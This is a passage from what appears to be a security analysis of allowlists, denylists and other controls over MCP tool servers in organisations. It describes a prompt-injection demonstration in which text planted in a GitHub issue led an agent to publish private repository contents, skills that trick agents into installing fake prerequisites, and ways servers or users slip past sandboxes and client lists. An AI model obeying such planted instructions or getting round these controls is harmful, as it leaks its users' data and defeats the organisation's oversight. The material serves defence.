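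An allowlist would have blocked the package from the first day in any organisation that hadn't approved it. But a reviewer could easily have approved it. Anyone who read the code on 16 September would have found nothing wrong, and Koi describes the developer as a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The best clue was that the publisher wasn't Postmark. An approval that also covered later versions would have let in 1.0.16 the next day.

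### Servers on the open internet

Researchers can download a local server's package and read it, but they can usually study a remote server only by contacting it. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gathered possible server addresses from eleven sources, including certificate logs, package registries, MCP catalogues and internet-scanning services. A program then sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and counted a server only if it replied correctly. Four runs between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them for security faults.

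Of those 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, the usual standard for granting an application access to an account without handing over a password. Some of the 380 relied on fixed tokens or keys instead, so not all were open to everyone. In the one run that counted open servers, 106 of 464 let anyone call their tools without credentials. Padilla also found 687 tools across the 640 servers that advertised the ability to run system commands without requiring a login.

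The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports, each of which Padilla checked by hand. One document search server put the user's search text straight into its database query, so a crafted search could return records that it should not have. Another would fetch any web address, including an internal one where its cloud provider issues credentials. These faults mainly endanger the machine that hosts the server. A user's agent is at risk if an attacker takes over that machine, because the attacker can then read what the agent sends and choose what it gets back.

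Between the third and fourth runs, three days apart, 193 of 464 servers (41.6%) stopped responding. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test systems and hosting platforms that restart. A denylist of addresses goes out of date quickly when this happens, because the same faulty code can reappear at a new address. An allowlist blocks the new address automatically, but it also blocks an approved server that moves until someone updates its entry. The servers Padilla rated critical were more stable than the rest, with only 9 of 41 disappearing.

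The study has a narrow base. Padilla worked alone, and cites a count by the scanning company Censys of more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026. By Padilla's account, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) covered 7,973 servers but checked only how they handled logins. Padilla's method also leaves out local servers, which outsiders can't contact. Because Padilla looked for vulnerabilities, the study does not estimate how many servers are malicious.

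### Malicious entries in public catalogues

The closest measurements of malicious code or instructions concern agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular job. Like a local tool server, it runs with the user's permissions, and people often find skills in catalogues that do little or no vetting.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two such catalogues in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones, then ran each in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and watched what it did. Two of the researchers reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and classified a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157, or about 1 in 630 of all the skills collected. One of these, `math-calculator`, did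 arithmetic but also gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

That rate could be too high or too low as a guide to tool servers. A single attacker published 54.1% of the malicious skills, and without those skills the rate would have been about 1 in 1,400. But Liu and colleagues also re-examined 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, and judged 1.9% of them to be attacks that their tests had missed. If the same share applies to all 4,130, there were about 80 more attacks and the rate rises to about 1 in 420, though this estimate is based on only about eight skills.

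The two catalogues removed all 157 skills, but only after the researchers reported them. On ClawHub, another skill catalogue, *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, some of which were still active when the report was published. It also found attackers republishing the same skill under new names and authors. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories and traced most of them to a few large campaigns. Of the 703 skills, 607 included instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first.

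If an attacker publishes dozens of copies of a tool server, a rule blocking the publisher could stop them all at once. But Claude Code and Copilot match servers by label, address or start command, so each copy would usually need its own denylist entry.

The evidence on malicious MCP servers consists mostly of individual incidents. Koi found a malicious MCP package in the March 2026 wave of GlassWorm, a campaign that also planted code in more than 150 GitHub repositories in a week. In August 2026 the self-spreading program Shai-Hulud compromised more than 440 npm packages. Five days later, OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found five infected GitHub repositories still online, one of which held the source code of a public MCP server. These cases and the eight days of `postmark-mcp` suggest that malicious servers often stay up for several days, but there are too few cases to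 give a typical duration.

### What an allowlist blocks

If malicious servers are as rare as malicious skills, more than 99% of the servers that an allowlist blocks are not malicious. The loss to users from blocking one depends largely on whether an approved server can do the same job.

Tang and colleagues used language models to sort 953,172 tools from the servers they had collected into 58,915 narrow functions. Of these tools, 98.5% had at least one alternative with the same function, and 74.1% had at least 20. Eighteen tools from different servers could send an email through Gmail, for example. The percentages are a little high, because only 85% of the 200 pairs checked were comparable. Nearly a quarter of the functions had only one tool, so staff who need one of those tools have no substitute if the organisation blocks its server. Alternatives only help if at least one is on the organisation's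 allowlist.

An organisation could shorten the wait by using a scanner to decide which servers to allow, but current scanners would block a lot of sound software. Only 56% of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real problems, and only 17% of those for command injection, a serious category. *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Island scanned 33,563 server builds and 49% produced at least one finding. Island doesn't treat those findings as confirmed vulnerabilities. Rejecting every server with a finding would therefore block about half of them, many without good reason.

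Automatically approving popular or verified servers would let insecure ones through. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You* examined 9,695 servers and found that those with verification badges had nearly as many security issues on average as those without. Kraishan found that servers with more GitHub stars were somewhat less likely to have a serious problem, but the effect was too weak to rely on.

### An illustrative estimate

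This example compares the two lists using assumed figures throughout. An organisation's staff install 400 tool servers a month, or 4,800 a year, counting each person's installation separately. One installation in 2,000 is of a malicious server, or 2.4 a year. In half of those cases the server is not yet on the denylist at the time, so the denylist lets through 1.2 harmful installations a year.

With an allowlist, reviewers examine servers before installation. If they miss one malicious server in five, an estimated 0.48 harmful installations a year remain, or about one every two years. The table shows the estimates with one assumption changed at a time.

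| Assumption changed | Harmful installations a year, denylist | Harmful installations a year, allowlist |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| None | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| 100 installations a month | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 630 malicious, as for skills | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 90% not yet listed | 2.2 | 0.48 |
| 10% not yet listed | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Reviewers miss half | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The number of installations and the share that are malicious affect both results equally, so they can't change which list does better. The allowlist does better if reviewers miss a smaller share of malicious servers than the denylist has yet to include. If reviewers first check the public malware records, and still miss one in five of the malicious servers not listed there, the allowlist figure falls to 0.24.

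Each assumption is open to doubt. The assumed unlisted share of one half may be too low, since the public record of `postmark-mcp` appeared only after the last possible download. The assumed rate of 1 in 2,000 is lower than the rate for skills, but a catalogue's rate counts every entry once, and staff probably install well-known servers more often than obscure ones.

Reviewers may miss more than one in five malicious servers. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes user studies in which many people had difficulty recognising malicious MCP servers, although professional reviewers should do better than ordinary users. The follow-up check by Liu and colleagues implies that their pipeline missed about a third of the attacks among its suspicious candidates. If reviewers also missed a third, the allowlist would admit 0.8 harmful installations a year, still fewer than the denylist.

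The averages also don't show how many people a single mistake exposes. Suppose each server on the allowlist has 20 users, so that the 4,800 installations involve 240 servers. Reviewers would then approve a malicious server about once in 40 years, but that mistake would expose 20 people at once, or every user in a fixed deployment. Approval may also encourage people to install a malicious server they would otherwise have avoided.

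Whether one large incident is worse than several small ones depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker needs only one developer's passwords to get into the company's systems, compromising one machine is enough, so having fewer incidents with an allowlist is a clear advantage. With a server like `postmark-mcp`, which steals each user's emails, the damage grows with the number of users.

An allowlist also requires reviewing many harmless servers. In this example, reviewers assess 240 servers a year to prevent 0.72 harmful installations, or about 330 reviews for each one prevented. That can be worthwhile if a single incident is expensive, depending on how many hours a review takes. The calculation leaves out merely badly written servers, which a careful reviewer might also catch.

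### Where a denylist does better

Under the same assumptions, a denylist lets nearly 4,798 harmless installations a year go ahead without a request or a wait. Staff can try a server on the day its developer publishes it, and the security team only has to act when it learns of a problem.

A denylist is also quick to use in an incident. An administrator who learns that a server is malicious can block it with one entry, without knowing who has installed it. An organisation with no list would have to contact staff and rely on them to remove the server. Catalogues and code hosts can be slower to act. For example, the repositories from the Shai-Hulud outbreak were still online five days later. Blocking a server can't undo earlier harm, and Postmark advised anyone who had used the fake package to search their email logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

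Organisations with an allowlist also need this ability. If a single entry approves every server on a supplier's domain, a denylist entry can block the one compromised address, as with the staging machine in the worked policy, while staff keep using the supplier's other servers.

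## Can an approved server still do harm?

An approved server can still do harm, because a list entry only identifies the server. Even if an administrator reviewed the server's code at approval, the code can change later while the entry still matches. An unchanged server can also pass on text that an attacker wrote.

### The same command, a different package

The start command `npx -y @example/mcp-server` specifies a package but no version. Unless the machine already has a usable copy, `npx` normally fetches the newest release. Two colleagues who use the same approved command can therefore run different code, and either can receive a harmful update, as users of `postmark-mcp` could.

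*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub repositories that contain configuration for AI coding agents. Of 1,063 assembled setups with MCP servers, 24.5% started at least one package without specifying an exact version. The researchers did not run any of the servers, and they looked for repositories that advertise agent tooling, so the share inside companies may be quite different.

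Version pinning solves the basic problem. If the administrator approves `npx -y @example/mcp-server@1.2.3`, Claude Code's exact matching blocks any command that specifies another release. Kiro's registry entries already fix the version, but Amp's do not.

Pinning a server to an approved version also keeps out fixes. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared official releases of several non-malicious servers. The November 2025 release of the reference Git server accepted an argument that made it create a file it should not have, and the December release rejected the same argument. Version 0.22.2 of DBHub, a database server, changed data in read-only mode, but version 0.22.6 did not. An organisation that had pinned either older release would keep the fault until somebody reviewed and approved the newer one.

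A pin also covers only the package it names, and most packages load others. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fixed the versions of 16 public MCP servers and repeated the same calls for eleven weeks. When they reinstalled four at the same versions, three tools returned different responses. The servers' shared development kit accepted a wide range of versions of a validation library, and the reinstall had installed a new one. Only the wording of some error messages changed, but a malicious release of that library could have been installed the same way.

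*Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) describes a related problem in npm. In simulations of how npm would have chosen package versions at past dates, pinning only the direct dependencies made it more work to deal with outdated and vulnerable packages. In large dependency graphs, it even increased exposure to malicious updates because of the way npm resolves versions. The simulations covered npm software in general, not MCP servers.

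The usual remedy is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies. An organisation can also install a server once, store the installed folder and approve only the command that starts this copy. The organisation is then responsible for distributing and updating the copy.

#### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and almost any change to the file produces a different value. An organisation that records the hash of the package it reviewed can reject every copy that differs, even one with the same version number. Pinning the digest of a container image works the same way for servers distributed as images. Each update needs a new hash. A hash of the main package does not cover its dependencies or anything the server downloads after it starts.

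A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. It needs less upkeep than a hash, since one trusted key can cover many releases, but it gives no protection if the key's owner turns hostile or someone steals the key. The same developer published the clean and the harmful versions of `postmark-mcp`, so a check on his signature would have accepted both.

Claude Code's command entries compare text, not files, so the organisation has to check hashes and signatures elsewhere, such as in the tool that installs the server.

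#### Isolation

Isolation limits the damage when a harmful version gets through. The organisation can run a local server in a sandbox that exposes one folder and a few network addresses, so that the server can't read the user's saved passwords. Somebody has to work out what each server needs, because a sandbox that is too tight will break the server.

Isolation also can't remove access the server needs to work. An email server has to read messages and reach the mail service. `postmark-mcp` added its hidden recipient to emails it was already sending, so blocking other network addresses probably wouldn't have stopped it.

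### Changes at the provider's end

A remote server can change without any change on the user's machine. The provider can replace the code, add a tool or rewrite a description, and an allowlist entry for the server's address will still match. The organisation has no package to pin or file to hash.

Some local servers have the same weakness because they pass requests to an online service. Chen and colleagues tested a tool that recommends pages from the Amazon Web Services documentation. Its answers differed slightly from the recorded ones after a day and completely after 55 days, although the server version on the test machine stayed the same. The answers from two other tools on that server did not change.

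Honest providers can cause trouble through routine maintenance. A request to create a repository that specifies only a name produces a private repository in version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server but a public one in version 1.3.0. Kim and Kang set up a hosted service with a fixed address and rolled it back from 1.4.0 to 1.3.0 while some calls were waiting. Every waiting call then produced a request for a public repository. A recorder caught the requests, so the test created no real repositories.

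The same can happen while a call waits for a person's approval. In another test by Kim and Kang, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a call that relied on a tool's default recipient, and the server changed that default before the user approved the call. All 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient, which the user had not approved.

### How often servers change

Four studies from 2026 measured how tool servers change after publication. Bharti (2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*) and Kraishan (2026) compared entries in the official registry over time. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *MCPEvol-Bench*) compared the tools in successive npm releases. Chen and colleagues (2026) called real tools repeatedly and compared the responses.

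| Study | What it compared | Period | Result |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Bharti | Registry entries of 19,099 servers, saved 120 times | 30 April to 28 July 2026 | 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days |
| Kraishan | Successive registry versions of 8,900 servers | September 2025 to August 2026 | 40.6% changed a description or other detail while their identifiers stayed the same, and 4.2% moved to a different host |
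| Liu, Hu and colleagues | Tools in 9,273 releases of 515 npm servers | Each server's release history | 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest release, and 22.1% had gone |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers from 59 tools on 16 servers | 77 days | 7 tools changed |

The two registry figures are closer than they look. Kraishan's percentages leave out servers that had published only one version, which make up more than half of the registry. Of all registered servers, 4,547, or about 21%, made at least one change to their advertised details. Bharti found that 19.1% had changed after 89 days, although this longer-term figure rests on few independent observations. Three-quarters of the servers Bharti followed never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all the changes.

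Registry data can't show whether a server's tools changed, because the registry doesn't store them. It holds a description of at most 100 characters, along with package names and addresses. Most of the unannounced changes Kraishan counted were rewritten descriptions, which may be harmless.

The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying, since an attacker who took over a registry entry would also change the host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations. An allowlist of addresses would catch such a move, but a client that trusts a public registry by server name could connect to the new host. Kraishan also found that servers with unannounced changes had about three times the odds of a serious flaw in their code. This is only a correlation, but it gives administrators an easy-to-check warning sign.

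*MCPEvol-Bench* has the best evidence on the tools themselves, and it suggests that approval of a tool list quickly goes out of date. The study counts a reworded description as a modified tool, though, and rewording was among the most common changes. It also tested 12 language models on 123 servers whose tools the researchers had altered in realistic ways. After the changes, GPT-5.4 did 13.7% worse at its tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 14.4% worse, so a well-meant update can also disrupt work.

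Chen and colleagues chose a small sample of servers with good reputations and read-only tools. Of the seven tools that changed, three reported the weather, which had also changed, three were affected by the reinstall, and one was the documentation tool. The researchers saw no sign of malice. None of the four studies measured how often providers make harmful changes on purpose.

### Comparing a server with what was approved

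*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, warned that MCP has no built-in way to verify tool definitions and that clients did not tell users when a definition changed. A client can save the tool list that the administrator approved and later check the server's tools against it.

When an administrator approves a server for a ChatGPT workspace, ChatGPT saves a snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. In the enterprise and education plans, the administrator sees a comparison of the old and new versions of changed tools, and new tools start switched off.

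The drawback is that approved tools can stop working. Calls may still succeed if the provider adds an optional input, but an incompatible change can make them fail until an administrator refreshes the list. OpenAI does not notify administrators when this happens, and staff can't tell from the error message that an update is waiting, so they may conclude that the server is broken.

Comparing descriptions also misses changes in behaviour that don't alter the description. The relevant description was the same in both releases of the Git server, and in both releases of DBHub.

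Chen and colleagues tried to close this gap with ProbeID, a system that tests a tool's behaviour. When the organisation approves a tool, ProbeID calls it with many test inputs and stores the answers. Before later use, it repeats some or all of the calls and refuses the tool if the answers differ too much.

Researchers tested the ProbeID check with an agent on 16 tasks, after replacing some tools with altered copies that kept the same descriptions. Without the check, the agent received wrong values in 93 of 1,476 verifiable calls, across 15 tasks. With it, the agent received wrong values in 20 of 1,159 calls, across 9 tasks, and ProbeID refused 102 calls. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behaviour. The benchmark scored every task as a success in all conditions, so the wrong values would have gone unnoticed without a separate comparison.

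The method did less well on the real servers. With a limit of 32 test calls per tool, it would have refused only three of the seven tools that had changed. It would also have refused one tool only because its call timed out. Three of the four changed tools it missed had only one stored test input.

Each check can require up to 512 calls, which may take minutes on a slow remote server. The organisation must also limit the calls to read-only tools or run them in a sandbox, because a test call could otherwise delete real records. A tool can also pass the check by answering normally while secretly doing something else, as `postmark-mcp` did.

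### Hostile text from an honest server

An approved server can put an agent at risk even when its code is sound and hasn't changed. Agents read whatever their tools return, and a language model can mistake instructions in that text for instructions from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

In a 2025 demonstration using GitHub's own MCP server, researchers planted instructions in an issue (a public comment thread) in a public repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent followed the instructions, read the owner's private repositories and published some of their contents. The server worked as intended. Pinning, hashes and saved descriptions would not have caught the attack, because the attacker had changed only the data.

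#### Limiting single tools

An organisation can allow a server but restrict which of its tools the agent may call. If the agent in the demonstration had been unable to write to public repositories, it could still have read the private ones but could not have published their contents that way. This restriction is inconvenient for the many developers who use an agent to open issues and propose code changes.

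In ChatGPT, administrators can allow all of an app's actions, only those that read data, or a custom selection, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. With a custom selection, they also decide how ChatGPT handles actions the provider adds later. Claude Code's permission rules can also restrict which actions are allowed.

A read-only limit depends on somebody classifying the tools correctly. Servers can label their own tools, but the MCP specification treats those labels as untrusted. The fault in DBHub shows that a read-only mode can fail even when its developers are honest. Reading isn't always safe, because a tool that fetches web pages can leak private data in the address it requests.

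#### Separating private data from public text

The organisation can also limit what the server's account can reach. An agent that signs in with access to one repository can't leak the others, whatever it reads. Running public and private work in separate sessions has a similar effect, as long as no session has access to both. Users then can't work across projects in one conversation, and they have more credentials to manage.

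A sandbox around a local server would have done little in the GitHub case, because the data left through the approved service that the agent needed for its work, and the attack did not require access to the user's files.

### Attested admission

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, June 2026) proposes combining a signed statement about each server with a fixed list of its permitted tools. Metere developed the scheme for Enclawed, a company that sells a secured platform for agents, and wants it to become an optional part of MCP. It was originally meant to let an agent use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without giving it every tool they offer.

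#### What the server signs

The server's operator publishes a small file at a standard web address on the same host as the server. The file lists the server's identity, publisher and version, and identifies it as an MCP server. It also lists a clearance, the most sensitive class of data the server may handle. The default scale runs from public through internal and confidential to more restricted levels, and hospitals or government bodies can use their own scales.

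The operator signs all of these fields offline with a private key, along with an optional list of the hosts where the file is valid. The signature does not cover the server's code or its tool descriptions, so the version number is only the signer's statement, and nobody can check it against the running program.

#### What the client checks

The organisation gives the client a set of trusted public keys and states the highest clearance each key may vouch for. Before the agent can call any tool, the client fetches the file and makes these checks, stopping at the first failure:

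1. The file is readable and identifies an MCP server.
2. It contains a signature and names the signing key.
3. The organisation trusts that key.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The organisation allows the key to vouch for the stated clearance.
6. The signature matches the contents of the file.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the connection requires.
8. If the file lists valid hosts, the client is connected to one of them.

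An operator who raises the clearance after signing fails the sixth check, and one who signs for a level beyond the key's authority fails the fifth. The last check stops an attacker from copying a genuine file to another host, but only if the signer listed the hosts.

In the strict version of Enclawed's product, a failure blocks the connection. The open version warns and lets the host program decide whether to continue. Both versions record each decision in a tamper-evident log.

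#### The closed list of tools

Each tool on an approved server needs its own approval. For every server, the organisation records the address, the required clearance and the exact names of the tools that the agent may call. The client refuses any other tool before it sends anything over the network, including one that the provider added after approval. It also checks clearance again at each call. The Gmail list contains tools that search messages and create drafts but none that delete mail, so the agent could not carry out a planted instruction to delete the mailbox.

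The Gmail connection does not use the signed file because Google doesn't publish one, and public servers generally didn't when the paper appeared. Enclawed relies on a locally signed connector, and the client skips the check of the server's own file. In the case that prompted the design, the protection comes from the organisation's own list of tools.

#### How Metere tested it

Metere ran 48 tests against simulated servers, and the system passed them all. A language model wrote the attacks. The client refused all 31 tool names disguised by methods such as changing case, adding invisible characters and joining commands together. It accepted the two valid signed files and rejected the 12 invalid ones. Earlier work on these tests had exposed a fault in the client, which did not yet check whether a file was valid for the host.

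In a larger run, the small open model Llama 3.2 generated 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged files. The client refused every one without sending any network traffic. In a live test with Google's Gmail server, the client forwarded a call to a permitted tool and blocked a call to one that was not on the list.

The large numbers add less than they seem to, as Metere also points out, because the client compares tool names exactly, so no variation can match, and a model without the private key can't produce a valid signature however often it tries. The tests are good evidence that the code follows its rules, but they don't measure how often the rules would prevent real attacks on an organisation.

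#### What it assumes

The design assumes that the client program and its set of trusted keys are intact and that signers keep their keys safe. The second assumption matters a lot because the client can't yet check whether a stolen key has been revoked. The signed file has no expiry date. Organisations that distrust each other can't safely share one installation.

An admitted server can still misuse the tools on its list, and the client doesn't examine the text they return. In the GitHub demonstration, the signed file would have been valid, so only the list of tools could have helped. Metere leaves changes in a tool's behaviour or inputs to a separate monitoring program, which would use the signed identity to identify the server it was watching.

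### False assurance

Some people object that an allowlist gives false assurance. Staff may take "approved" to mean "safe" and stop paying attention, although the approval applies only to the server as it was when reviewed. In Kraishan's census, half of the servers that changed at all first changed within a day of publication.

An allowlist still leaves far fewer servers to watch. With a denylist, the same changes and planted text could come from any server that staff might install. Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day in the registry, or roughly 1,160 in a month. At the same rate, 50 approved servers would have about three changed descriptions a month, although popular servers may change more often than average.

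A security team that rechecks only the servers that change most often would probably miss most changes. When Bharti ranked servers by their past changes and rechecked the top 5%, this caught about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions then changed, and only about 10% once newly published servers were included. Most of the servers that changed had no history that could have ranked them near the top. Bharti therefore recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and periodically checking the whole catalogue, which is far easier with 50 servers than with 19,000.

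An approved server can still do harm if nobody keeps checking it. An entry in a Claude Code allowlist has no field for an expiry date, so a server that nobody has looked at for two years loads just as readily as one approved yesterday.

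## Which servers escape the list?

A list controls only the servers reached through the program that enforces it. A strict allowlist in Claude Code, for example, has no effect on the servers a developer uses through an unmanaged agent. An organisation can also enforce its decision outside the client by controlling which programs may run on each machine, sending remote traffic through a gateway, or running the catalogue from which staff install servers.

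| Where the check happens | What it covers | What it misses | Who can change it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The client | Servers that this client loads, local or remote | Servers in other clients, and what a server does once it is running | The product's administrators, and usually anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| The device | Programs that start on the machine, whichever client starts them | Remote servers, and scripts that run inside a permitted program | The team that manages the devices, and users with administrator rights |
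| A network gateway | Calls to remote servers that go through it | Local servers, and any connection that takes another route | The team that runs the gateway |
| The catalogue | Servers that staff install from it | Servers that staff add by hand | The catalogue's owners |

### Clients that don't enforce the list

GitHub's central lists covered the Copilot app, the command-line client and VS Code when they launched on 6 August 2026. GitHub (2026) extended them to JetBrains' code editors on 18 August. GitHub's reference for managed settings also includes cloud sessions, but not Visual Studio, Eclipse or Xcode. GitHub (2026) said in August that it was working to support every Copilot client.

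Some servers escape the list even in a supported client. In August, GitHub applied the settings file to users whose Copilot licence came from the enterprise or one of its organisations, so it might not cover a contractor with a licence from elsewhere. In cloud sessions, the lists don't apply to servers defined in a repository's custom agent profile, a file that sets up a specialised agent. GitHub advises administrators to use a firewall to block the web domains these servers need to start.

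Old client versions are another gap. Qoder's clients enforce the organisation's rules only from a certain version onwards, so an administrator who turns on an allowlist has to check that everyone has updated. GitHub is stricter with its newer sandbox setting. Once an administrator adds it, Copilot clients too old to support it cannot connect.

Claude Code's lists cover the servers it loads itself, including connectors it fetches from a user's claude.ai account. But when someone starts a local session from the Claude desktop app, the app supplies the connectors directly, and Anthropic says no MCP setting applies to them. An allowlist could therefore block a user's Slack connector in the terminal while the same connector works in the desktop app.

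Anthropic explains that an owner can close this gap by removing the connector for everyone in the organisation's claude.ai settings. The organisation can also block the connector's tools there, which removes them from ordinary chats too, or turn off Claude Code in the desktop app. On Team and Enterprise plans, only administrators can add connectors, so an administrator has at least approved any connector the list doesn't cover.

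In cloud sessions, the lists apply to connectors, but a proxy rewrites each connector's address, so an entry for the original address doesn't match. An allowlist therefore blocks a connector that the administrator meant to permit, and a denylist presumably lets through one meant to be blocked.

Every other vendor's client needs its own list. Amp uses a setting called `amp.mcpPermissions`. Cline, a coding agent that runs inside VS Code, still blocks local servers through a setting called `mcpMarketplaceEnabled`, although its extension no longer has a marketplace. Claude Code and Claude Desktop both have a setting called `managedMcpServers`, but Anthropic warns that each needs a different format. An administrator who has to write one policy in four formats will sometimes get one wrong.

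Many developers use more than one client. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites Snyk data from nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server and 43% ran two or more AI coding environments. Snyk sells security tools to organisations with such environments, so its sample may not represent developers in general.

Smaller clients often have no controls that an administrator could use. Majeed and colleagues found that most of the applications they studied had a way to switch servers or tools off, but they counted lists and switches that the user controls. 20.0% of the applications had neither such a list nor an approval step before a tool ran, and most of those only kept a log.

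These applications are also hard to inventory because they have no standard configuration file. Among those that used a file, only 30.7% used the most common name, `mcp.json`. Some applications (14.8%) kept their list of servers only in a database, which could be the browser's own storage. ChatMCP uses a file on desktop computers and phones but browser storage on the web.

Clients also differ in who can change their lists. GitHub reads its settings file from the main branch of a private repository, so anyone who can commit there can change the policy for the whole enterprise. If the enterprise lets teams override a setting, GitHub gives someone in several teams the least restrictive of those teams' values. Any process with administrator rights can replace Claude Code's managed file.

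### What a running server can do

A client's list doesn't restrict what a server does once the server has started. Qoder states this most clearly, saying that the feature is not a "runtime security sandbox". Its clients check a server when they read its configuration, install it, start it and call its tools, but they don't control which files the server reads, which other programs it starts or where it sends data.

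A separate GitHub setting lets administrators require local MCP servers to run in a sandbox that limits their access to files and the network. Copilot can also refuse to run if the sandbox isn't available. If the policy allows exceptions, though, users can turn the sandbox off for the rest of a session. In VS Code, the sandbox covers only some types of session. On Windows, the rules about which hosts a program may contact work only if the program follows the proxy settings, and a malicious server can ignore those settings. The sandbox doesn't contain remote servers, because they run elsewhere.

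A server list also doesn't cover what an agent does without an MCP server. An agent that can run commands may install a package or call an online service directly. Canale and Soulis point out that agents do this with all the rights of the user who runs them. An organisation that blocks a server because of the service behind it also has to block the other routes to that service.

### Controls on the device

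Application control, a feature of some operating systems and device-management products, restricts which programs may start. It is the closest match to the allow-by-exception policy that NIST describes, and it applies to a local server no matter which client launches it.

Many local servers are scripts, usually started through `npx`, `uvx` or Python, so the program running on the device is a general-purpose one such as `node.exe` or `python.exe`. The same program can run an approved server, a malicious one or the developer's own tests. A rule that identifies only the program has to allow or block all three, and a company that employs JavaScript developers can't block Node.js. A finer rule would also have to identify the script or package, so somebody would have to approve each one.

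Application control is probably more useful for deciding which clients may run. Most commercial clients are signed products that a rule can identify, so a company could permit only clients that enforce its server list. This would miss agents that run as extensions inside a permitted editor. For example, a rule that allows VS Code also allows Cline unless the company restricts extensions separately. It would also miss home-made scripts of a few dozen lines, which have no product name or signature.

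Microsoft has begun to offer something similar for named agents. Canale and Soulis report that Microsoft's administration centre can list agents such as ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama and Claude Desktop on company machines. The feature is in preview and can block only one of the agents it lists.

A user with administrator rights can undo most controls on a device. Canale and Soulis recommend removing those rights and using application control to restrict virtualisation software, because programs inside a virtual machine don't appear among the host's processes. Many developers will object, since they use administrator rights and virtual machines in their daily work.

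### A network gateway

A gateway is a service that receives calls from clients and passes permitted ones on to remote servers. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) describes one that decides whether to allow each tool call based on the agent, the user and the inputs. It can add the password or key itself, so the agent never holds it, and remove personal data from requests and responses. It also records the calls it refuses. A client's list can do none of this, but a gateway can do it even for clients that have no list, as long as they connect through it. Snowflake, a data-platform company, gives no measurements of how well gateways work.

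A gateway doesn't cover traffic between a client and a local server, because the two communicate inside the user's machine. If the local server contacts an outside service, a gateway on that route may detect the request but won't necessarily link it to an agent's tool call. Some organisations could run such servers centrally as remote servers, but that doesn't suit a server that works with files on the user's laptop.

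Remote traffic can take other routes too. Unless the organisation blocks direct connections, a client can contact a server without going through the gateway. Canale and Soulis describe further limits of watching traffic from the network:

- The network shows a connection to a service but not the program that opened it, so an approved client and an unapproved script look the same.
- Laptops often work outside the company's network, where only proxy software on the laptop itself can see the traffic.
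- Newer encryption can hide the name of the server that a program is contacting.
- Discovery tools depend on a catalogue of known services. Microsoft's has more than 31,000 applications and a category for MCP servers, but the tool cannot find an application that isn't in it.

A denylist has the same weakness as these discovery tools.

Snowflake describes an extension to MCP, published in June 2026, that lets a company's sign-in service decide which servers each employee may use. Because the decision is tied to the employee's work account, it should hold in any client that supports the extension. The extension can't cover servers that don't require a sign-in, though, and Padilla found many of those on the open internet.

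### The catalogue

A catalogue makes approved servers easy to find and install. It restricts people only if something else prevents them from adding servers by hand. GitHub calls its own registry method less secure than managed settings because users can bypass the name check.

GitHub acknowledged in *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025) that the allowlist check relied on names, and promised additional validation in future releases. GitHub says that strict enforcement to prevent people from installing servers outside the registry is still not available. In Eclipse and Xcode, the allowlist controls also require a pre-release version of Copilot.

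A company therefore has a weaker check on staff who write iPhone apps in Xcode than on those who work in VS Code, although both groups use Copilot. The company could accept the difference, move the Xcode users' agent work to a supported client, or turn off MCP for Copilot entirely.

Enterprise and organisation owners can change the registry policy, according to GitHub. An enterprise's policy overrides an organisation's. If someone has Copilot seats from two organisations with equally strict policies, the most recently uploaded registry applies. An owner in one organisation can therefore change which servers that person may use while working for the other.

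Plugins, which have their own catalogues, can also include servers. Copilot administrators can limit plugin installation to approved sources. An organisation that restricts servers but not plugins should check whether its server list also covers servers bundled in plugins, as Claude Code's does.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

Managed clients can report what they run. Claude Code, for example, can export the names of the MCP servers and tools people use, and an administrator can compare them with the approved list. Agents in unmanaged clients are harder to find, and Canale and Soulis built an open-source tool to find them on Windows computers.

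Their Agent Detector looks for AI agents in general, including any MCP servers they start. It searches for 39 known tools by traces such as program names, installed extensions and configuration folders. To find home-made agents, it looks for programs that are connected to a known AI service and have started a command shell. It reads the computer's records and sends nothing over the network. When it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

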